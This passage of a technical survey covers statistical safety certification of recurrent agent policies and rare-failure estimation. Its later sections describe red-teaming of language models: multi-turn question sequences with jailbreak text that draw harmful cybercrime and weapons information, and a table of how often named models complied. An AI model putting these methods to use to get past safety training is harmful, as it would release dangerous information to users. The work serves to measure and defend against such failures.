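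Estimating u is easier, because every hidden state that the finished policy has at s in a new run is feasible. The share of these states that C rejects would reveal some gaps in the training data, particularly if the new runs include random actions or unusual starting positions. Common histories would still count more than rare ones, so the estimate could miss a group of histories that seldom occurs.

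Without these labels, the guarantee holds only for the hidden states that C accepts. For the 16×16 grid, between 0.3% and 1.3% of the volume of these states violates the property, with at least 99% confidence.

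## How should rare violations, many situations and several agents be handled?

The interval from 0.3% to 1.3% for the 16×16 grid is wide because the margin from Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the observed rate. The margin is the same whether half the sample violates the property or none of it does, although chance variation is much smaller when violations are rare. The number of samples needed for a margin of ε grows with 1/ε², so measuring a rate to within one in a million with 99% confidence requires about 2.6 trillion samples.

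### Exact bounds for rare violations

The Clopper–Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of violations in n independent samples. If k of them are violations, the upper limit is the rate p at which seeing k or fewer would have probability δ. With no violations, the condition is

(1 − p)^n = δ

so p = 1 − δ^(1/n). For the 10,368 samples in Marzari and Marchesini's worked example, with δ = 0.0005, the limit is 0.073%, while Hoeffding's margin is 2%. A single violation would raise the limit to 0.10%. Showing with 99% confidence that a rate is below one in a million takes 4.6 million samples without a violation.

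For a two-sided interval, the analyst gives each side half of δ. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. The exact interval requires substantially fewer samples even for rates near 50%, where it is widest. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate that a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 samples, compared with 18,445 for the Hoeffding-type bound. They advise against using the Hoeffding-type bound to estimate probabilities.

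Budde and colleagues also warn against stopping sampling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. The width depends on the estimate, so sampling can stop on an unrepresentative sample, and the interval then misses the true rate more often than it should. Each RNN-ProVe draw takes so little compute that an analyst can fix a large sample size n in advance.

Correcting RNN-ProVe's proof widened its margins. On the two smaller navigation grids, exact bounds would narrow them by more than the correction widened them, but on the 16×16 grid by only about a quarter as much. In the table, exact bounds are applied to both the sampling error and the classifier's error rate, and margins are in percentage points. The assumptions about the validation set are the same as before, including that it is as large as the accepted sample.

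| Grid | Published margin | Corrected margin, Hoeffding | Corrected margin, exact bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 8×8 | 1.05 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 2.61 | 17.2 | 13.7 |

On the two smaller grids, the classifier made almost no mistakes on its test set, and nearly all of the corrected margin came from Hoeffding's inequality. On the 16×16 grid, most of the margin came from the classifier's mistakes on the test set, so replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a better bound would help little.

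When a sample contains no violations, the exact lower limit on the violation rate is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Such a sample can't distinguish a policy that fails once in a billion times from one that never fails. To estimate a rate this small, the analyst has to sample in a way that produces more violations.

### Importance sampling

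Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which violations are more common. It then corrects for the change by giving each sample a weight:

w = probability under the true distribution / probability under the proposal

The estimate is the sum of the violating samples' weights divided by the total number of samples.

Take the one-number memory with the margin 0.6 − h and inputs that are 1 with probability 0.1. The histories 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 each have probability 0.009, and 1, 1, 1 has probability 0.001. If the analyst makes 0 and 1 equally likely, each history has probability 0.125. The weights of the three violating histories are then 0.072, 0.072 and 0.008, and the expected estimate is

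0.125 × (0.072 + 0.072 + 0.008) = 0.019

This is the true rate of 1.9%. Violations now make up 37.5% of the sample, and the estimate's variance is about 20 times smaller than with plain sampling, so about a twentieth as many samples give the same accuracy.

A poor proposal can make the estimate worse, because a violation that the proposal almost never produces gets a very large weight when it does occur. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) limit the weights by sampling from a distribution focused on likely failures with probability α and from the true distribution otherwise, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

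Weighted samples don't follow a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply. Dietrich and colleagues use a bound that depends on the observed variance of the weighted results. In a test with a car that must brake behind another, the gap between their bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for a binomial bound. But if the search finds no violations, their formula gives a weaker limit than plain sampling. With α = 0.5, 10,368 samples and δ = 0.0005, the limit is 0.37%, five times the exact binomial limit.

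Long histories are harder to handle because a history's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.1 at each step, and the analyst raises this probability to 0.5. Over 30 steps, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is about 2.8 million. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

The analyst also needs some idea of where the violations are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that importance sampling is likely to return zero when examples of the behaviour are hard to find. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) suggests learning from related but less robust agents, which fail more often. With this approach, evaluation took minutes to hours instead of days in humanoid control and simulated driving. For a recurrent policy, an engineer could collect histories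 that caused violations earlier in training and sample similar ones more often when testing the final network.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't require the analyst to know where the violations are. It replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks from a method that Kahn and Harris published in 1951. Applied to hidden states, their algorithm would work as follows:

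1. Draw N hidden states from the chosen distribution and compute the margin f(h, o) for each.
2. Find the level that separates the tenth of the states with the lowest margins from the rest.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are N states again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that raises its margin above the level. A standard correction, the Metropolis–Hastings rule, keeps the copies in line with the original distribution.
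5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

Suppose h is uniform between 0 and 1 and the margin is 0.999 − h. The first round keeps values above about 0.9, the second keeps those above 0.99, and the third keeps those above 0.999, where the margin is negative. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, which is the length of the violating region. Each further round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, so estimating a rate of one in a million takes about six rounds.

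If no violation exists, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report a rate of zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. This is a statistical judgement and does not prove that the network is safe.

They tested the method on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verifier had shown that 172 could be violated. Splitting found a violation of each of these 172, typically in about 3 seconds. Plain sampling missed eight, even with 10 billion samples per property and about 3 minutes per run.

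The estimate is unbiased only under ideal conditions, including perfect sampling at every level. In practice, copies can remain too similar to the states they came from. Webb and colleagues got more accurate results by using more random steps and by keeping a tenth of the states in each round rather than a quarter or a half.

### Splitting over feasible hidden states

To use splitting with RNN-ProVe, an analyst could start from hidden states that the classifier accepts and reject every step to a state it doesn't accept. This would measure violations that make up a very small share of the accepted volume, but the classifier's mistakes would still limit the accuracy of the result. If the classifier is wrong on 0.01% of draws and accepts one draw in eight, its mistakes can shift the violation rate by 0.08 percentage points, which is 800 times a rate of one in a million.

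Gaps between feasible states can also keep a search from finding violations. In the world without consecutive 1s, extending each feasible value of the one-number memory upwards by 0.05 leaves a gap of 0.075 below the violating interval, which starts at 0.625. If none of the initial draws lands in that interval, copies that move in steps shorter than 0.075 can never reach it. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, report that existing methods can break down when failures lie in several separate regions, and propose a method that searches the regions in parallel groups.

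A fitted probability distribution could replace the classifier. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, fit one to the recorded internal activations of small language models. They then use splitting to estimate how often a model's top choice is a particular word or symbol, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their score is the margin between that word or symbol and the strongest alternative.

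For models with one and four layers, the estimates were closer to the true values than those of an earlier activation-based method, by a measure that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally. But some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to the fitted distribution, which didn't match the extremes of the real activations. A distribution fitted to hidden states would be especially hard to trust, because it would give positive probability to states that no history produces.

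Splitting whole histories avoids this problem. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a version that saves the simulator's complete state whenever a run reaches a new level, then starts several new runs from that point. For a recurrent policy, the saved state must include both the hidden state and the environment's state. Every hidden state found this way is feasible and comes with the history that produced it.

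Suppose the one-number memory violates the property only after 1, 1, 1, which has probability 0.1%. Of 1,000 runs, about 100 start with a 1. The analyst copies these to make 1,000 again, and about 100 of them receive a second 1. After another round of copying, about 100 receive the third. Plain sampling of 1,000 runs would produce one violation on average.

The copies must be able to diverge, so the policy or the environment must be partly random. The analyst also needs a score that shows whether a run is getting closer to a violation. The margin f(h, o) is available at every step, even before the agent observes o, but a low value early in a run may be a poor sign of a later violation if the memory soon fades. *SCARCE* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in tests of AI systems by learning the score from data. According to the paper, a related splitting method needs about 100,000 samples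 to estimate a probability of one in 100,000, while plain sampling needs 10 million.

### Counting violations in ordinary runs

If violations aren't too rare, the analyst can count them in ordinary runs of the policy. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, developed such a test for organisations that buy a policy and can't inspect its network. An episode fails if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, so a policy can't appear safe by ending every episode early. They use the number of failed episodes to calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate. They repeat the test with different amounts of noise in the observations and actions to find the conditions under which the policy is reliable enough.

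The procedure never uses the network's internal values, so it would also work for recurrent policies. To measure the violation rate in a state s, an analyst could count only the first visit to s in each run. Later visits share part of their history with the first, and treating them as independent would make the result look too certain. For the same reason, GS and colleagues reset the simulator and draw new noise before each episode. With a recurrent policy, the analyst must also reset the hidden state.

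The bound doesn't use a feasibility classifier, so it avoids the problems with RNN-ProVe's proof. But the method can be very slow for rare situations. If one run in a million reaches s, collecting 10,368 visits takes about 10 billion runs. At 30 steps per run, a physics simulator that computes 1,000 steps a second would need about ten years. Placing the agent directly in s is faster, but it doesn't determine which hidden state the agent should have there.

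The result also applies only to the conditions of the runs. In the one-number memory with the margin 0.6 − h, the violation rate is 1.9% when each input is 1 with probability 0.1, but 15.3% when that probability is 0.3. If the analyst has saved the histories, importance weights can convert results from one setting to the other without new runs. For example, in converting from 0.1 to 0.3, each run with the inputs 1, 0, 1 would count seven times, because the probability of that sequence rises from 0.9% to 6.3%. The conversion can't account for histories that were impossible under the original conditions.

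### Many situations

A certificate for one cell of the grid has probability δ of being wrong. If an engineer certifies all 64 cells of an 8×8 grid at 99% confidence each (δ = 0.01), the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could be as high as 64%. It would be 47% if the errors were independent.

The standard solution allows each cell a failure probability of δ/64. The chance that any certificate is wrong is then at most 64 × δ/64 = δ, even if the errors are related. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) applies this rule to medical predictions. It divides the failure probability equally among all its tests and patient groups and uses Clopper–Pearson limits for each.

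The extra cost per cell is small because δ enters the sample size only through a logarithm:

n = ln(2 × 64 / δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 2% and δ = 0.0005, dividing δ by 64 raises n from 10,368 to 15,567 samples per cell. A million situations would require only 27,637 per cell. With exact bounds and no violations in 10,368 samples, the same division raises the upper limit on the violation rate from 0.07% to 0.11%.

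All 64 cells together need about a million accepted hidden states, which RNN-ProVe could draw in less than a second. But the classifier's error rate also has to be measured in each cell, and this could take about a million labelled hidden states, which are much harder to get.

Separate certificates are worth the extra work because the average violation rate can be low even when one cell is dangerous. For example, the average over 64 cells is 1% if the agent fails 64% of the time in one cell and never in the other 63. Weighting cells by how often the agent visits them can lower the average further. If one run in a thousand reaches the dangerous cell, violations occur there in only 0.064% of all runs, but an agent pushed into that cell would still fail most of the time.

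Dividing δ also protects the analyst from being misled when picking the cell with the highest estimate. If every cell has a true rate of 1% and the analyst draws 1,000 samples in each, the highest of the 64 estimates will typically be about 1.8%. The analyst can still safely report that cell's interval, because the probability that all 64 intervals contain their true rates is at least 1 − δ.

Certificates for single cells don't determine the risk of a whole run. Suppose a route always passes through ten cells, and the agent violates the property on 1% of its visits to each. The probability of at least one violation is 9.6% if the violations are independent. But if one early event leaves a hidden state that causes the violations in all ten cells, the probability is only 1%.

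Memory has the opposite effect when an accident requires several violations in a row. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, from tests of whether AI agents can complete dangerous tasks. The same hidden condition, which holds with probability r, decides whether the agent succeeds at each of two steps. Tested separately, each step has a success rate of r, so treating the steps as independent gives a probability of r² for completing both. The true probability is r, so if r is 1%, the agent completes both steps 1% of the time rather than the estimated 0.01%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore require a limit on the success rate after every possible history, not just on average.

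### Several agents

Marzari and Marchesini say a team violates a property when at least one of its agents does. They measure how common violations are by the highest violation rate of any single agent. Both definitions give the same answer about whether violations exist, but the highest individual rate isn't the probability that the team violates the property.

If the individual rates are p_1, p_2 and so on, the probability that at least one agent violates the property satisfies

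max(p_i) ≤ P(any violation) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + …

The team's failure rate is lowest when the other agents fail only when the worst agent also fails, and highest when no two agents ever fail together. On the 20×20 box-pushing grid, the worse robot's rate was about 1.7%. If both robots had this rate, the team's rate would be between 1.7% and 3.4%. For ten agents at 1.7% each, the range would be 1.7% to 17%.

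Reporting the worst agent's failure rate helps in deciding which policy to retrain, but it can underestimate how often pushes fail. The large box moves only if both robots push, so pushes fail at least as often as the worst agent does. If either robot could do the job alone, the team would fail only when both robots failed, and the worst agent's rate would be too pessimistic.

Marzari and Marchesini say that each agent can be assessed separately because it acts only on its own information. The agents' failures can still be dependent, so their individual failure rates don't determine how often the team fails. Suppose two robots must both push, and each stores in memory the same signal, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If both fail to push after a 1, the team fails half the time. If one fails after a 1 and the other after a 0, the team always fails. Each robot fails 50% of the time in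 both cases, and assuming independence would give a team failure rate of 75%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how strongly failures overlapped in 18,000 missions where one language-model agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for one agent reduced the overlap. If two robots had the same 90% overlap and individual rates of 1.7%, the team's rate would be 1.8%, close to the lower end of the range. The robots in box pushing have separate policies and see different cells, so their failures may overlap much less.

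The published margins also appear to be calculated as if only the worse robot had been tested. Both estimates must be accurate to be sure which robot is worse, so each should get half of δ. This would raise the margin on the 20×20 grid only from 2.12 to about 2.20 percentage points.

An analyst has to sample the agents together to find the team's actual rate. The analyst can run both robots in the same simulation and record whether at least one misses the push. Each run then gives one yes-or-no result, so Clopper–Pearson applies directly to the team. The runs must be independent of each other, but the robots' failures within a run can be correlated. When only some combinations of agents have joint results, Bhardwaj and colleagues compute the lowest reliability consistent with all of those results. In a test with four agents, increasing the joint measurements from 10 to 14 raised this guaranteed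 reliability from 25% to 41%.

RNN-ProVe would need a classifier that judges pairs of hidden states, because two separate classifiers can each correctly accept a hidden state even when no joint history produces both. For example, one robot's hidden state might encode that the shared signal was 0, and the other's that it was 1. On the 20×20 grid, each pair has 64 entries, twice the size of the largest memory Marzari and Marchesini tested their method on.

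## Do these methods extend to larger models and other kinds of memory?

The agents in the RNN-ProVe experiments have memories of at most 32 entries and receive observations from a finite set. A robot that works from camera images has continuous observations and may store tens of thousands of numbers, and a language model stores the whole conversation. An analyst can still ask which histories lead either system to a prohibited action, but has to redefine what it means to fix the observation and what counts as a feasible memory.

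### Continuous observations

If observations can take any real value, the violating set can have a positive volume. Suppose each input to the one-number memory can be any number from 0 to 1, with the margin 0.6 − h as before. After three inputs, h can be anywhere from 0 to 0.875, and values of at least 0.6 make up 31.4% of that range. If the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, the probability of a violation is lower, at 18.6%, because most combinations of inputs put h near the middle of its range.

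Fixing the observation is harder with camera images, which almost never match exactly, than in a grid world, where two histories can end in the same observation. The analyst can instead use a small range of observations O and ask whether some history leads to a hidden state h and an observation o in O with f(h, o) ≤ 0.

Both h and o must come from the same history. Suppose the memory stores the previous sensor reading, consecutive readings never differ by more than 0.1, and the margin is o − h + 0.15. If O runs from 0.4 to 0.6, h can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Combining the lowest o with the highest h gives a false violation, with a margin of −0.15, because no history produces that pair. The true margin never falls below 0.05.

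The solver that Hosseini and colleagues use can keep each observation paired with its hidden state, because both are real-valued variables in the same program. Sampling is harder, because the analyst can use only runs whose observation falls within O. Halving the range for each of ten sensor readings leaves roughly one usable run in 1,024. For images, the analyst needs a compressed description of what the camera shows.

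### Memories with thousands of entries

Drawing hidden states uniformly from a box stops working long before a memory has thousands of entries. Suppose the feasible states fill a smaller box that covers 90% of the range of each entry. With 544 entries, the size of a robot's memory described below, a draw is feasible with probability 0.9^544, or about 1 in 10^25. If a feasibility classifier accepted 5% of the draws, practically all the states it accepted would be infeasible.

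Sampling whole histories avoids this problem because the number of runs needed for a binomial bound doesn't depend on the size of the memory. Exact methods don't avoid it, since they are already hard to apply to networks with a few dozen units.

### Gated networks and state-space models

An LSTM carries two vectors from one step to the next, and the hidden state h in the definitions has to include both. One of them, the cell vector, has the update

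c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

where the multiplication is entry by entry. The entries of f_t and i_t lie between 0 and 1, and those of g_t between −1 and 1. Each entry of c can therefore grow by up to 1 per step, so the box H has to widen as histories get longer. A GRU's entries stay between −1 and 1 if the memory starts at zero.

State-space models have a simpler update. The basic kind computes

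h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

with fixed matrices A and B. The one-number memory is an example, with A and B both equal to 1/2. Because the update contains no ReLU, a single star set can describe the hidden states exactly after any number of steps, provided that each input varies independently within a range. The splitting returns when the inputs depend on the policy's actions, or when the network stacks several such layers with nonlinear steps between them.

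In Mamba, a state-space model, the matrices depend on the input. The first layer's update is still linear in the memory h when the input is known, but over a range of inputs the matrix and the memory both vary, so the analyst has to bound their product, as with a GRU or an LSTM. Hosseini and colleagues note that their formulation can accommodate LSTMs and state-space models such as Mamba, but their experiments on policies with memory used only simple recurrent networks. Their solvers also require a piecewise-linear update or a piecewise-linear approximation of it.

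Checking only short histories would also miss much of what a long memory can contain. An input's effect on the one-number memory fades to a thousandth of its original size in about ten steps. If an entry of a state-space model keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, the same fading takes about 6,900 steps.

### Latent states from which a robot can't avoid failure

Some failures, such as spilling sweets from an open bag, are easy to see but hard to express in equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) handles these failures with a world model. This is a network that compresses camera images into a vector z, called the latent state, and predicts how z changes after each possible action.

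They train a classifier on labelled images to compute a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is already visible. They then look for a function V that satisfies

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′))

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. Suppose the robot has just jerked the bag upwards but nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ(z) is 0.5. If the best action leads to a latent state with V = −0.1 and every other action to something lower, V(z) is −0.1, and a spill is unavoidable.

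The set of latent states with negative V resembles the violating region, but it isn't specific to one policy. A poor policy can also fail from a latent state with positive V, where a better policy would have been safe. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use V as a filter that replaces the policy's action when the predicted next value is too low.

They approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, because calculating it exactly is intractable for a latent state of 544 numbers. Feasibility matters here too, because an arbitrary starting vector might not correspond to any observation. They therefore start from a recorded observation and let the world model predict at most 25 steps, so that the latent states don't drift too far from the data.

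The filter was tested on a simulated car with one obstacle, a simple case where the correct answer could be computed. It received images and the car's heading, and misjudged 2.4% of states. A version that received the car's true position instead of images misjudged 1.9%. The filter kept the car safe for 240 of 250 difficult starting points, compared with 246 for the other version. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter labelled states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

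Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%. In one recorded failure, V became negative at step 14, but the blocks did not fall over until step 28.

On a real robot arm, the latent state had 98,304 numbers (256 × 384). A deliberately weak policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. With so few runs, the 95% intervals for the spill rate are wide (45% to 92% without the filter and 8% to 55% with it). The filter also worked for bags of the same brand in other colours but failed to prevent spills from stiffer bags of another brand.

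These are empirical failure rates, and the observation varies freely within each run. Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances", because the world model, the classifier and the approximation of V can all be wrong.

### A check for unfamiliar latent states

A world model can make badly wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into an unfamiliar danger zone and the world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. The paper's filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. If their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter treats the step as a failure.

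They set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that ranks new data against held-back data. The score of each of the N held-back runs is the level of disagreement that only a small, chosen share of its steps exceeds. With the scores ranked from smallest to largest, the threshold is the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉. With 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th score. A new run from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 95%.

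This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar steps pass the check, so it can't bound the robot's failure rate. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical assurance covers only this component. An equivalent guarantee for RNN-ProVe would limit how many feasible hidden states the classifier rejects.

In a test where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3. Another method, which judged the latent state without the action, recognised only 56%, because the world model can turn an unfamiliar situation into a latent state that looks familiar.

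In another test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack from 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with UNISafe. But the extra caution raised the share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure from 1% to 8%.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) instead compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the robot's next observation. Large errors widen a region around the current latent state, and the filter uses the lowest value of V in that region. Cao and Bansal prove a guarantee about how often the region is wide enough over a finite run. The method needs errors observed while the robot acts, so it can't certify a policy before deployment.

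### The stored context of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, whose memory grows with the conversation instead of compressing the past into a vector of fixed length. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer stores vectors that the model uses to process later tokens.

The model's weights and the tokens together determine these vectors, so a stored context is feasible only if some token sequence produces it. The analyst can therefore search over token sequences without needing a classifier to rule out impossible vectors. But there are too many sequences to list. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, the size used in some of the experiments below, there are about 7 × 10^46 sequences of ten tokens.

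In a conversation, the user writes some of the tokens and the model writes the rest, so a history is feasible only if the model could have produced its part. The natural choice for the fixed observation o is the user's latest message, with everything before it as the history.

Language models usually pick tokens at random, so the same history can lead to a harmful reply on one occasion and a harmless one on another. The violation rate for a message o is then

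r(o) = Σ P(history | o) × P(harmful reply | history, o)

where the sum runs over all histories. Estimating it requires a distribution over histories as well as a way to measure the chance of a harmful reply after each one.

### Certificates over conversations

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) sample conversations instead of using a fixed list of test prompts. Their main tests cover 68 harmful goals, 28 related to chemical and biological weapons and 40 to cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100 of them.

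They draw sequences of these questions in four ways. The first puts the questions in random order and gives each a 20% chance of including a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around safety training. The second links questions with similar meanings, and the third also requires the last question to be close to the harmful goal. The fourth tends to choose questions closer to the goal after the model answers and further from it after the model refuses.

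The model receives each question together with the earlier questions and its replies. Another language model, GPT-4o, judges whether any reply reveals the harmful information. For each goal and sampling method, Wang and colleagues run 50 conversations and compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits for cybercrime.

| Model | Random order with jailbreaks | Related questions | Related, ending near the goal | Adaptive |
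|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |

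These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones. Jailbreaks worked best on DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, while gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4 failed more often in conversations with related questions.

The intervals are statistical bounds for the chosen distribution. The replies in each conversation are feasible because the tested model writes them, but the researchers decide which questions a user might ask. All sequences would have to be equally likely for the intervals to bound the fraction of possible sequences that can cause a catastrophic reply, and they generally aren't when each question has to resemble the one before. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that an interval of 40% to 60% means at least 40% of the possible sequences can cause such a reply. The judge can also make mistakes. If it misjudges 3% of conversations, the true rate can differ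 from the measured one by up to 3 percentage points.

Some of the examples closely match the two routes to the same grid cell, because the latest message stays the same and only the history changes. In these examples, several models refused a question when it was asked alone but answered it after other questions, including some not directly related to it.

The main statistics don't isolate the effect of conversation history. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower limit on the failure rate for conversations was more than five percentage points above the rate for single questions in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and sampling method. But a conversation counts as a failure if any reply is harmful, so longer conversations have more chances to fail. If each of five questions had an independent 10% chance of a harmful reply, 41% of conversations would fail even if history had no effect.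 To measure the effect of history, an analyst could fix the last question, sample only the earlier turns and judge only the last reply. The same binomial bound would apply.

Bounds for single turns give weak guarantees for long conversations. If a model is safe on each turn with probability at least 0.9, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that it is safe on all 20 turns is only 0.9^20, or about 12%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets a stronger guarantee by grouping similar stages of a conversation into modes, with separate bounds for turns within a mode and for moves between modes. If the bounds are 0.99 for each of 17 turns within modes and 0.9 for each of three moves, the guarantee rises to 0.99^17 × 0.9^3, or about 61%. The method takes the worst case over the feasible sequences of modes, so the guarantee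 depends on which moves the analyst allows.

### Very rare outputs

Fifty conversations without a harmful reply only show that the rate of harmful replies is probably below 7.1%. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center posed the problem of estimating probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. The task was to estimate how often transformers with one, two and four layers output a given token on random inputs, when they always choose the highest-scoring token.

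They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured those probabilities directly with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. One of the eight input distributions consisted of random tokens from Python code and always ended with a colon, so the latest observation stayed fixed while the history varied. But the tokens were independent of each other, so most of these histories would never appear in real code.

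Importance sampling gave the best results. The strongest alternative took the activations, or internal values, just before the output, divided each into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Some of these combinations may be impossible for any input to produce, just as simple interval bounds admitted impossible hidden states. Parulekar and Liu found that this method tends to overestimate probabilities, especially the smallest. It still scored better than their own splitting method when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

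Wu and Hilton remain interested in using activations because searching for examples can be hopeless. They describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how likely that hash is. Such estimates rely on an assumption about the network, so they aren't bounds.

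A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), holds the entire input fixed and estimates the probability that the whole reply is harmful, which is the second factor in the formula for r(o). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

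The method reduces the number of samples needed by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful replies more likely, then correcting for the change with importance weights. It matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording wasn't meant to deceive the model. A precise estimate for one history may therefore be a poor guide to the probability for another.

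*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also fixes the prompt, but samples only from the original model. It shifts sampling towards informative partial replies, much like splitting applied to whole histories. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) varies the prompt instead. It searches a continuous space and rounds each point to the nearest tokens, so every prompt it tests is a real token sequence.

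Like splitting, such searches need a good score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which is motivated by models that act as agents, identifies the ideal score as the probability that the event will eventually occur. But before the first token, this is the probability the analyst wants to estimate. It is also hard to learn from ordinary runs, because they contain so few examples of the event. The paper therefore guides the search with a rougher score, which doesn't have to define the event or estimate its probability.
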